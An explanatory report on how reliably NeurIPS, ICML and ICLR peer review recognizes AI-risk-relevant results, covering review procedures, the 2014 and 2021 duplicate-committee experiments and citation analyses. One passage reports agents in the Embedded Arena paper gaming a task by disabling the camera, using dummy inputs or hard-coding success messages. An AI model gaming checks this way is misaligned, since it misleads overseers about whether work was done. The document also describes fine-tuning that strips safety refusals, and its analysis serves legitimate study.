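# How reliably machine learning peer review recognizes results that matter for AI risk

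## How conference review works and what it would mean to recognize a risk-relevant result

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer programs learn from data. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences. Before each conference, volunteers from the field read the submitted papers and recommend which to accept, a practice called peer review. The three major conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The first NeurIPS, in Denver in 1987, drew around 600 scientists and had 90 papers in its proceedings. The 40th, in December 2026, has about 35,000 attendees and 7,896 main-track papers, according to *NeurIPS 2026*, an article by Sokolov and Kogan (2026) for the cloud company Nebius.

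Nobody reads 7,896 papers, so acceptance, and even more a prize or a talk on the main stage, affects which findings people outside a small specialty hear about. Some of those findings bear on AI risk, the chance that AI systems do serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Finding such results is not the purpose of program committees, and whether they do so anyway depends first on how they work.

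### From submission to decision

Authors submitting to NeurIPS in 2026 had to file an abstract by 4 May and the full text by 6 May, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) limits the text to nine pages, plus references and appendices, and requires authors to leave out their names. They may still post a preprint, a public version that has not been reviewed, under their names.

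Reviewers then read and score the paper, and an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. A senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs, and the program chairs run the whole process. Before reviewing, reviewers "bid" by marking the papers they would like to read, and software combines the bids with a measure of each reviewer's expertise to assign papers. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the program chairs relied less on bids that year because they had evidence that some reviewers acted in bad faith. They suspect that the change brought other kinds of noise into the reviews.

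Reviewers can be junior. ICML asks them to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author, while area chairs must have at least the standing of junior faculty. ICML aims to assign four reviewers to each paper and get at least three good-quality reviews. It also aims to give each reviewer five or six submissions, and in 2026 reviewers had four weeks to write their reviews. The first people to judge an alarming result may therefore be students with four or five other papers to review that month.

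At NeurIPS each reviewer writes an assessment, rates the paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means "fairly confident" and covers reviewers who did not check the mathematics carefully. Reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material.

Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a short first meta-review naming the points that will determine the decision. Authors may then answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They can report new results but cannot upload a revised paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper, after which the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors. ICML limits the exchange with authors to three rounds of at most 5,000 characters. These discussions can distort the scores,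 so a final score does not always reflect what the reviewer thinks. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a back-and-forth with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

NeurIPS tells area chairs to concentrate on the reviewers' comments, so the decision is not an average of the scores. It also tells them to write a justification as thorough as a full review if they want to overrule a unanimous panel. Area chairs settle their decisions with the senior area chair, who takes the hard cases to the program chairs. In 2025 the program chairs often sided with area chairs who argued for accepting a paper against its reviewers' advice. They also rejected highly rated papers when an area chair had found a serious flaw late. In 11 cases they reversed a decision because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other papers. In 2026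 NeurIPS notified authors of the outcome on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline.

In the middle of the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the platform that hosts the reviews, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors' replies, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer where the discussion would have led. The overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, which the organizers took as a sign that these measures had worked. This is weak evidence, since the overall pattern could hold even if the disruption changed the decisions on many individual papers.

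Most accepted papers become posters, which the authors present standing beside a printed sheet. A smaller group is labeled spotlights, and a very small group gets orals, which are talks to an audience. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that at NeurIPS 2021 the senior area chairs and program chairs made this choice together, considering interest to a broad audience as well as scores. There were 2,019 posters, 260 spotlights and 55 orals that year. For 2025, Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, an outside count that falls 15 papers short of the official total, lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals, or one oral for every 280 submissions.

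Prizes come from an even smaller pool. For its 2026 main-track awards, NeurIPS (2026) started with about 85 candidates, roughly 70 with high reviewer scores and roughly 15 nominated by an area chair. The program chairs voted to cut the list to 14, heard each paper's area chair argue for it, and picked four best papers and two runners-up. A paper without high reviewer scores could become a candidate only if its area chair nominated it.

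### The present scale

The ICLR and ICML organizers reported similar figures for their latest complete rounds. ICLR's appear in a retrospective on the 2026 process, and ICML's appear in a fact sheet (ICML, 2026).

| Conference | Main-track submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

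Authors withdrew 5,042 of the ICLR submissions, and the organizers turned away 779 for breaking the rules. Of the 13,763 that received a decision, 39% were accepted. Since authors tend to withdraw after bad reviews, the lower acceptance rate, which counts all submissions, better describes how selective review is. Sokolov and Kogan count 7,896 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2026 but don't give the number of submissions. Their ICML count is 200 below the official one, so their NeurIPS count is best treated as approximate.

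NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions in 2020 and more than twice as many in 2025. In 2025 it used 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or one area chair for every 13 papers. The program chairs had to take on many first-time area chairs, and they concede that reviewers may lack the background for topics whose expert communities are only now forming. This matters for AI risk, where many of the topics are new. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues also complain of "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme, and they think that generative AI tools have made the problem worse.

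### What makes a result risk-relevant

A risk-relevant result is a finding that, if true, should noticeably change an informed person's estimate of what AI systems can do, how soon, or how safely. Because of the condition "if true", a claim that a widely used safeguard fails is relevant before anyone has confirmed it, and its relevance is the reason to check it. The informed person already knows the preprints and company announcements, so a paper that repeats common knowledge does not qualify. "Noticeably" can reasonably be read as a shift of about ten percentage points in the person's probability for some concrete statement, though a move from 1% to 5% should also count when the statement describes a catastrophe.

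Suppose a paper presents a new method that raises a model's score on a standard programming test from 71% to 72.5%, and the experiments are clean. Anyone who follows the field expected a gain of about this size, so the result changes no estimates. The paper may still deserve acceptance. ICML tells its area chairs to accept work that is technically sound, well written, not redundant and useful to at least part of its community, and this paper meets all of those criteria.

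A headline score can also leave out the part of a result that matters. Sokolov and Kogan describe a single-author NeurIPS 2026 paper, *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents*, in which the language model GPT-5.4 wrote the program that controls when it plans and when it calls a tool. In other systems, engineers write that program. The new system solved 171 of 300 programming tasks, and Codex CLI, an existing coding tool, solved 172. But the new system used 51 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, while Codex CLI used 156 million. Cutting token use by two thirds might well change an estimate of how soon people will run such agents in large numbers.

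In the second case, the result matters because it lowers cost. An example would be a training method that lets a university group reproduce, on a small budget, an ability that only a few companies had. The ability is not new, and the method may only reorder known steps, but an informed person should now expect many more groups to have that ability soon. Any safety plan that relied on a handful of careful developers has also become weaker.

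The NeurIPS 2026 best paper award to *Nemotron-Cascade* comes close to recognizing a risk-relevant result. *Nemotron-Cascade* trains a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, in one subject area at a time so that each stage can have its own settings. The model has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It beat its much larger teacher on three programming tests and reached silver-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. How much this should change anyone's view of AI risk depends on what the training cost and who else can repeat it. NeurIPS's announcement of the prize described the engineering problem and the scores but addressed neither question. The award shows that a committee can pick out a paper of this kind, but it is no evidence that the committee chose the paper for its implications for risk.

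Suppose a company trains its model to refuse requests for help with dangerous biology, and a researcher shows that an hour of further training on harmless text removes the refusals. The researcher has not built anything or improved a score, but people who relied on the safeguard should stop doing so. Such work can be submitted under the contribution type for negative results that NeurIPS introduced in 2026. The paper doesn't have to include a remedy, but it must contain more analysis than a report that an experiment failed, and its finding must run counter to "a popularly held understanding".

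NeurIPS (2026) gives as a model *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016), which showed that the usual explanations could not account for how well neural networks handle data they have not seen. Requiring surprise makes sense for that paper but works poorly for demonstrations that a safeguard fails. If specialists already think a safeguard has a 60% chance of failing, a solid demonstration that it fails will surprise few of them, but it will still raise their estimate to nearly 100%. A reviewer who applied the rule literally could mark the demonstration down as unoriginal. Authors who foresee this problem can avoid the rule by submitting under the general type.

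A risk-relevant observation can also appear in a paper about something else. In *Embedded Arena*, another NeurIPS 2026 paper on Sokolov and Kogan's list, AI agents had to fit a vision model onto a tiny chip. Some cheated by switching off the camera, feeding in dummy inputs or hard-coding a success message. By late 2026 an informed reader expects agents to do this, so the example changes their estimate of AI risk only a little. But even if it had been the first such example, reviewers would still have been scoring a paper about chips.

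These cases show that importance for risk is separate from the qualities people usually praise in a paper. ICML itself tells reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact. The benchmark paper is sound but unimportant, and a first, rough demonstration that a safeguard fails may be important even if it is full of gaps. Novelty is also a poor guide, since the cheap training method could matter a great deal without containing a new idea.

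A topic's popularity can change without its importance changing. Sokolov and Kogan compared the abstracts of papers at ICLR in April 2026 with those at NeurIPS in December. The share that mentioned chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, fell by about 40%, but the question of whether people can supervise a model by reading that reasoning did not become correspondingly less important. NeurIPS acknowledges that fashion affects reviews and warns area chairs that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment, "to the advantage of the papers on more mainstream approaches".

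### Reliability, validity and the two ways to fail

Reliability is how much two independent reviews of the same paper agree. Validity is how well a review score measures what we want to know, in this case the paper's importance for AI risk. Suppose two committees each accept 25 papers from the same 100, of which 10 are risk-relevant.

Suppose two committees review the same 100 papers, 10 of which are risk-relevant, and each accepts 25. If both reward polish, they might accept the same 25 papers, including 2 of the risk-relevant ones. Reliability is then perfect because the committees agree on every paper, but the detection rate, the share of risk-relevant papers accepted, is only 20%. Random selection would average 25%. Now suppose the committees look for importance but judge in haste. They agree on only 15 of the papers they accept, so 20 papers are accepted by one committee and rejected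 by the other, but each committee accepts 7 of the 10 risk-relevant papers. Someone who wants to find risk-relevant results should prefer the hasty committees, although they agree less.

Poor agreement between committees limits how valid their scores can be. We can treat a score as the sum of a stable part, which a second committee would reproduce, and random error unrelated to anything else about the paper. If the two committees' scores correlate at r, the stable part accounts for a share r of the variation in scores, and no outside quantity can correlate with the scores more strongly than the square root of r. Beygelzimer and colleagues found an r of about 0.58 for average scores at NeurIPS 2021, which puts the limit at about 0.76. The true correlation with risk relevance could be anywhere below that, and could be zero if reviewers are agreeing about a paper's polish.

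Peer review can fail by missing an important result or by promoting one that is unimportant or false. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 were risk-relevant, and that the committees accepted 70 of them and missed 30. About one in 76 of the 5,290 accepted papers would then be risk-relevant, compared with one in 216 submissions. Review would have made risk-relevant papers nearly three times as common, but readers would still have to find them among more than 5,000 other papers.

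Rejection is seldom final, because researchers can post a preprint and soon submit to another conference. ICML announced its 2026 decisions on 30 April, four days before abstracts were due at NeurIPS, but NeurIPS did not announce its own decisions until late September. A finding about how soon AI will gain some ability can lose much of its value in those five months.

The consequences of promoting the wrong paper vary more. An unimportant paper wastes some reading time, but a false one can do harm, especially if it is reassuring, because a company may rely on a safeguard that a prominent paper wrongly reports as effective. A conference that accepts more papers will miss fewer important ones but promote more unimportant or false ones. The best cutoff therefore depends on which mistake is worse, and it may differ for a conference program and for someone watching for danger.

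### Why the evidence relies on proxies

Counting either kind of error requires knowing which papers were risk-relevant, and nobody has a list of them. No study has directly measured how well reviewers recognize these results. Such a study would need a panel of experts to judge a large sample of accepted and rejected papers without knowing the decisions, and the experts would often disagree. Researchers already disagree about papers' general merit. In a NeurIPS 2021 survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues summarize, authors with one accepted and one rejected paper ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed with each other about as often.

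Rejected papers are also hard to find. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of every accepted paper, but it publishes those of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. For 2025, Paper Copilot has 251 rejected papers, out of more than 16,000 submissions that were not accepted. An outsider studying NeurIPS scores therefore sees mostly accepted papers and has very few rejected ones to compare them with.

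Researchers use indirect measures of whether review recognizes risk-relevant results. Agreement between committees measures reliability, which sets an upper limit on how well review could select papers but doesn't show how well it does. Citation counts are closer to a measure of popularity than of importance for risk. Measures of whether a paper changed the direction of later work are more relevant, but a field can change direction for reasons unrelated to safety. Case histories preserve what reviewers wrote about a paper, but they nearly always start with one that later became famous, so they miss risk-relevant results that reviewers rejected and everyone then forgot.

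## How far two independent committees agree

The direct way to measure the reliability of conference review is to give the same paper to two committees and compare their decisions. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021. Both times the committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

### The two experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions, divided the reviewers into two groups at random, and split the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but reviewers did not. Four papers dropped out, and the results for the other 166 were as follows.

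| 2014 | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. This was not very surprising, since Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20% beforehand, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%. The accept precision, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other committee also accepts, drew more attention. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both, so the accept precision was about half. This estimate is rough because there were so few acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 64%.

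The disagreement rate and the accept precision come from the same table. The disagreement rate looks low because most submissions are rejected by both committees. The accept precision is more useful to someone reading a conference program, who sees only the accepted papers.

The 2021 repeat covered 882 papers, five times as many as the original. Each paper had two sets of reviewers and two area chairs, who reported to different senior area chairs. The program chairs told neither committee that a second one existed.

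| 2021 | Second committee: spotlight or oral | Second committee: poster | Second committee: reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee: spotlight or oral | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| First committee: poster | 9 | 74 | 94 |
| First committee: reject | 13 | 83 | 462 |

Authors withdrew the remaining 118 papers after seeing the reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement. The 2021 committees split on 203 papers, or 23.0%. One accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common, so 203 of the 401 acceptances (50.6%) were of papers the other committee rejected. Huang (2026) warns in *The Review Lottery* that this number is easy to misread. In 2014, 50.6% was the accept precision, the share of acceptances that the other committee confirmed. The accept precision in 2021 was 49.4%.

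Some of the disagreement in 2021 may come from how authors replied to reviews. They had to answer two sets, and some admitted that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores. In 50 cases the authors commented on that copy alone. These cases can't explain much of the disagreement, because NeurIPS accepted every paper with a split decision except four with fatal flaws, and it accepted only two of these 50, so few of them can have had split decisions. Authors who answered both sets with unequal care could have had a larger effect, but nobody knows how many did.

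### Comparison with chance

Two committees that accepted papers at random would also agree on many of them. If each accepted a share p, the chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it would be p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the papers on average. In 2021 p was 0.227, which gives a random disagreement rate of 35.1%. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less. In 2014 p was about 0.25, which gives a random rate of 37.5%, and the real rate was 31% lower than that.

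Beygelzimer and colleagues see no evidence in this comparison that decisions became noisier, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. The 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

Acceptance by one committee still suggests that a paper has a better chance with another, though the second could easily reject it. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected.

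### The top of the ranking

Agreement about spotlights and orals matters most to someone who relies on conferences to surface important results, because these papers are the most likely to reach people outside a specialty. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a spotlight or oral, the other chose 25, and three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have shared 0.8 papers on average, so three is better than chance, though with such small counts the overlap could easily have been one or six. Six papers got an oral from one committee and a poster from the other.

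Each committee also rejected 13 of the other's spotlights. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues' first report on the experiment, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, notes that this was more than half of each committee's spotlights. The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 spotlights and orals combined (48%) and 177 of the 347 posters (51%). So a spotlight or oral was almost no better than a poster as evidence that a second committee would accept the paper at all.

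Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because choosing talks involves guessing what will interest the audience, and sensible people can differ about that. But 51 of these papers were singled out by at least one committee, and a reader who followed only one committee's highlights would have seen about half of them.

### Why a stricter conference is more arbitrary

In 2021, area chairs could flag decisions that the program chairs might move up or down a grade. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these flags to work out how outcomes would have changed if the conference had been stricter or more generous.

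| Papers that count as accepted | Share accepted | Disagreement rate | Random baseline | Accept precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlights and orals only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 37% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 49% |
| Actual acceptances plus rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 57% |

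(The paper gives 5.8% for the first disagreement rate, but its own table of outcomes yields 48 of 882, which is 5.4%.)

Stricter conferences have lower disagreement rates only because committees that accept almost no papers have few chances to disagree. The committees' advantage over chance shrinks as conferences get stricter, from 35% to 25% and then to 8%.

Two committees agree less about the very top papers because a very high score usually takes both a good paper and lucky reviewers, and the luck does not carry over to a second committee. Average scores from the two committees in 2021 correlated at 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations above the mean, a paper's expected second score is 0.586 times its first. The cutoff for the top 22.7% is about 0.75, and papers above it average 1.33. Their expected second score is 0.78, just above the cutoff, so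 about half of them would get in again. For the top 3.1%, the cutoff is 1.87 and the average above it is 2.26. The expected second score is 1.32, well below the cutoff, and roughly one paper in four would clear it again. The real committees agreed even less on spotlights and orals, perhaps because those choices also involve a judgment about audience, though the comparison rests on three papers.

Best paper awards are even more selective. No one has had two independent committees choose the same awards, but the same arithmetic applies to any prize that depends on high reviewer scores.

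### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence wanted to know how much of a score belongs to the paper and how much to the person who gave it. They modeled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share. The offset *b*ⱼ is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's individual opinion of this paper. Most papers had several reviewers and most reviewers had several papers, so about 6,000 scores were enough to estimate how much each part varies. The variances were 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for individual opinion.

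Program chairs can estimate a reviewer's offset and subtract it, a step known as calibration. That leaves a variance of 1.28 from *f*, the part of the score that reviewers share, and 1.27 from individual opinion, so about half of the variation in a calibrated score is opinion that other reviewers of the same paper do not share. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared half "objective quality", which is too generous because *f* would also include any taste that all reviewers have in common, whether or not it has anything to do with merit.

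The model attributes about half of the variance in calibrated scores to individual reviewers' opinions, which is probably an underestimate. Under the model, the scores of two single reviewers correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores and consider the figures consistent. But a committee averages at least three reviewers, which cuts the variance from individual opinion from 1.27 to about 0.42, so two committees should correlate at about 0.75. Their simulation, which averages three reviewers, gives an accept precision of about 63%, compared with the 50% they observed. They note that the small sample could explain the gap.

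Discussion is another likely cause. Reviewers on one committee read each other's reviews before they settle their scores, and in the model, agreement they reached through discussion then looks like an effect of the paper itself. Working backward from the correlation between separate committees avoids this problem. The 2014 figure of 0.55 then implies that two independent reviewers' scores correlate at only about 0.29. For 2021, Huang gets 0.26 if committees had four reviewers and 0.32 if they had three. Adding reviewers increases reliability, but each one adds less than the last. If one review has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three has 0.56, the average of six 0.72 and the average of twelve 0.84.

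Reviewers' opinions differ partly because they notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims. Most of these are papers that at least one committee liked, since the reviews of most rejected papers are private. The other committee made at least loosely the same point for only 34% of the claims, and exactly the same point for 12%. Most issues (81%) were each raised by only one reviewer. The model may have missed some matches, so the real overlap could be higher.

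Liu and colleagues also had a language model check reviewers' claims against the final versions of 101 papers. It found that the papers clearly refuted 18% of the concrete claims, such as a complaint about a missing reference that was there. Authors may have added some of that material after the review, which would make the reviewers look worse than they were.

If one reviewer in five would think of a paper's bearing on AI risk, there is a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power) that no one on a committee of four will raise it. Even if one reviewer raises it, the others may not consider it important.

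### The ceiling on validity

To derive the square-root limit on validity, let X be the average score that a committee gives a paper, S the average of X over all the committees that could have reviewed it, and E = X − S. The difference E depends on which reviewers the paper happened to get, so across many papers it is uncorrelated with any fixed property of the paper.

Two committees give X₁ = S + E₁ and X₂ = S + E₂. Since E₁ and E₂ are independent, all that the scores have in common is S, and their correlation is

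r = Var(S) / Var(X).

Now take any property Q of the paper, such as its importance. Because E is uncorrelated with Q, the covariance of X with Q equals the covariance of S with Q. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

Corr(X, Q) = Corr(S, Q) × √r.

No correlation exceeds 1, so Corr(X, Q) is at most √r. This limit is 0.77 for the 2021 committees, where r was 0.586, and 0.55 for a single review with a reliability of 0.3.

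Scores would reach the ceiling only if S, the judgment of the whole pool of reviewers, correlated perfectly with relevance to AI risk. If that correlation were 0.4, a committee's score would correlate with relevance at 0.31 and account for about 9% of the variation in it. The 0.4 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the true figure. It could well be lower for results whose importance few reviewers can see. For example, if one reviewer in twenty understands why a finding is alarming and scores it four points higher, S rises by a fifth of a point.

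### Simulating a second committee at ICLR

Duplicating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work. Huang tried to estimate the same disagreement rate without a second committee, using the public scores and decisions for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, which cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews.

Huang first separated the paper's effect on ratings from the reviewer's, much as Cortes and Lawrence did, but analyzed each year separately and allowed for changes in ICLR's rating scale. The method treats each rating as a coarse measure of the reviewer's underlying opinion and estimates what share of the variation in those opinions comes from differences between papers. Huang then fitted a rule that predicts acceptance from the average and spread of a paper's scores. For every paper that received a decision, the simulation draws a plausible quality, generates two new sets of scores around it, and applies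 the rule to each set. Huang repeated this 1,000 times and counted how often the two decisions differed.

| ICLR | Papers with scores | Paper's share of variation | Reviewers per simulated committee | Simulated disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 489 | 58% | 3 | 19.7% |
| 2018 | 969 | 43% | 3 | 25.1% |
| 2019 | 1,555 | 48% | 3 | 22.8% |
| 2020 | 2,561 | 44% | 3 | 22.8% |
| 2021 | 2,974 | 38% | 4 | 21.6% |
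| 2022 | 3,375 | 47% | 4 | 22.4% |
| 2023 | 4,919 | 43% | 4 | 23.3% |
| 2024 | 7,262 | 41% | 4 | 23.8% |
| 2025 | 11,513 | 43% | 4 | 24.2% |

Huang checked the method against the real committees of NeurIPS 2021. Excluding the 118 withdrawn papers, which never received a decision, raises the committees' disagreement rate to 203 out of 764, or 26.6%, with a margin of error from 23.6% to 29.8%. At the same acceptance rate, the simulation for ICLR 2021 gives 24.0% with three reviewers per committee, which is within the margin, and 21.9% with four, which is below it. Four reviewers is the more realistic number, because Huang counted 3.9 reviews per paper in a public copy of the NeurIPS 2021 data, and the 2,319 reviews that Liu and colleagues analyzed also average 3.9 per committee. The method therefore fails the more realistic test and makes committees look more consistent than they are.

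Huang offers two explanations. One is the discussion effect that is also a problem for the 2014 model. The other is that the decision rule always gives the same decision for the same scores, whereas real area chairs may decide differently. When Huang let the simulated decisions vary at random according to the fitted probabilities, the rate with four reviewers rose to 25.7%, inside the margin. This change treats everything the rule cannot predict as chance, so the increase is an upper limit on the effect of the second cause.

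The test is also much better at catching an overestimate of the paper's share of the variation than an underestimate. The simulation still passed when Huang cut that share to 20%, as if reviewers were about twice as noisy, but it clearly failed at 70%. The ICLR figures are therefore probably somewhat too low, although Huang does not claim to know the net error, partly because ICLR and NeurIPS are different conferences.

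### Whether agreement is getting worse

Huang's disagreement rate shows no clear rise over the years once withdrawn papers are included, although many researchers believe that review has become more random as conferences have grown. Without those papers, and with two reviewers per committee in every year, the rate rises by 0.62 percentage points a year, a slope that chance alone would rarely produce. But authors withdrew a quarter of the papers in 2025 and, according to the records, none in 2017. Withdrawn papers mostly have low scores that two committees would agree to reject, so removing them raises the disagreement rate among the remaining papers. When Huang put them back, the slope fell to 0.21 points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero.

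With ICLR's actual number of reviewers, the slope is 0.25 points, also indistinguishable from zero. ICLR went from about three reviewers per paper to about four in 2021, which offset some of the rise. The share of variation due to the paper shows no significant trend either. A modest trend could easily go undetected in nine yearly values with three changes of rating scale, so Huang concludes only that the data do not establish that review is becoming more of a lottery.

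Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that agreement between reviewers declined in ratings from before or early in the discussion. Huang had only final scores, recorded after the discussion. From 2023 to 2027, as the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458, the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19 in Arbuzov and colleagues' model. At 0.19, the square-root rule limits the correlation between a single review and the paper's quality to 0.44, where quality means whatever the reviewers' opinions have in common.

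A simulation ran each conference twice, accepting 32% of papers each time. The second run accepted 56% of the papers the first had accepted in 2023, and 47% in 2027. A paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027. These figures are simulated from early ratings, and the decisions for ICLR 2027 are still to come.

From 2023 to 2025, reviewers of the same paper differed from each other about as much as before, so careless reviewing is not the obvious cause of the drop in agreement between committees. But papers' average ratings moved closer together, leaving fewer clear accepts and more papers near the acceptance threshold, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. Most of the further drop in 2027 comes from a change in procedure. ICLR moved to a four-level rating scale, and papers had 3.1 reviews on average by early November,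 down from 3.9 the year before.

Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores, so the two analyses are compatible. It is still unclear which scores to trust. At ICLR 2025, two reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.15 before the discussion and 0.33 after it. If reviewers had been correcting real mistakes, separate committees should also have moved closer together, but at NeurIPS 2021 the correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. Some authors neglected one of their two copies, which may have hidden a larger gain, but this is the only direct evidence, and it suggests that much of the agreement after discussion is specific to the committee.

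### How many splits are real disagreements

Many split decisions seem to have been close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and got feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent saw no real disagreement and called the paper a borderline case that could have gone either way. Another 45% stood by their own committee, and 7% thought the other committee had been right. The disagreement rate also drops from 23.0% to 16.0% if a poster marked as able to move down counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a rejection marked as able to move up counts as agreeing with an ordinary poster.

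Any conference with a fixed number of places has to choose among many similar papers, and a second committee will always choose a little differently. This is a fair defense of the reviewers, but it is less reassuring to someone looking for risk-relevant results, because reviewers judge which papers are borderline by overall merit. A rough but correct demonstration that a safeguard fails could be borderline and still matter more than most of the posters, and its chance of acceptance would then be close to 50%.

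Other splits were not close. In some, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions and each was unanimous. The 26 papers that one committee placed near the top as spotlights and the other rejected are also hard to call borderline.

### Consistency is not correctness

Two committees can agree perfectly because both favor polished papers or, in an example from Cortes and Lawrence, because both count a paper's references. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating and revising papers, reports that committees of language models disagree less often than the human committees of 2014 and 2021 did. The models may have better judgment, but models with similar training may also make the same mistakes, and comparing their decisions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

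Arbuzov and colleagues show how agreement can rise while selection gets worse. They simulated first-round scores for ICLR 2025, then applied the kinds of changes reviewers made during the actual discussion. The changes depended only on where each score stood relative to the others, so they added no new information about the papers. The correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that deserved selection on quality fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also bring in new information, but the public scores do not show how often this happens.

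Cortes and Lawrence argue that when committees will make mistakes, some inconsistency is useful because it keeps them from rejecting the same type of paper every time. This matters for work on unfashionable risks because authors can resubmit. A paper with an independent one-in-four chance at each of three conferences has a 58% chance of getting into at least one. If all three committees share an objection to its subject, they will agree perfectly, but the paper will never get in.

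## Whether review scores predict later citations

Two committees can agree and still choose the wrong papers, so researchers have also compared review scores with citation impact, a paper's later citation count on a logarithmic scale. Papers with higher scores tend to get more citations, but the relationship is weak and nearly disappears among accepted papers. Part of this weakness comes from how the studies select their papers, but not all of it.

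### The 2014 submissions seven years later

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the NeurIPS 2014 submissions on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. They measured citation impact as log₁₀(1 + citations), so a rise from 9 to 99 citations counts as much as a rise from 99 to 999. Without the logarithm, a few highly cited papers would determine the result.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the average quality score had a correlation of only 0.05 with citation impact, even though NeurIPS had asked reviewers to make fine distinctions at this level. An 8 meant the top half of accepted papers, a 9 the top 15% and a 10 the top 5%. The standard error was also 0.05, so the true correlation could be zero and is unlikely to be above 0.15.

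Cortes and Lawrence then looked for the 1,264 rejected papers by searching for similar titles that listed the submission's contact author. They found 680, of which 427 had been published at another venue and the rest were available only as preprints or files on the web. For the 680 papers, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.04. One of them had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

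"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" concludes that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. "Good" is an overstatement even for the rejected papers, because the correlation between their scores and citation impact was 0.22, which means that scores account for about 5% of the variation.

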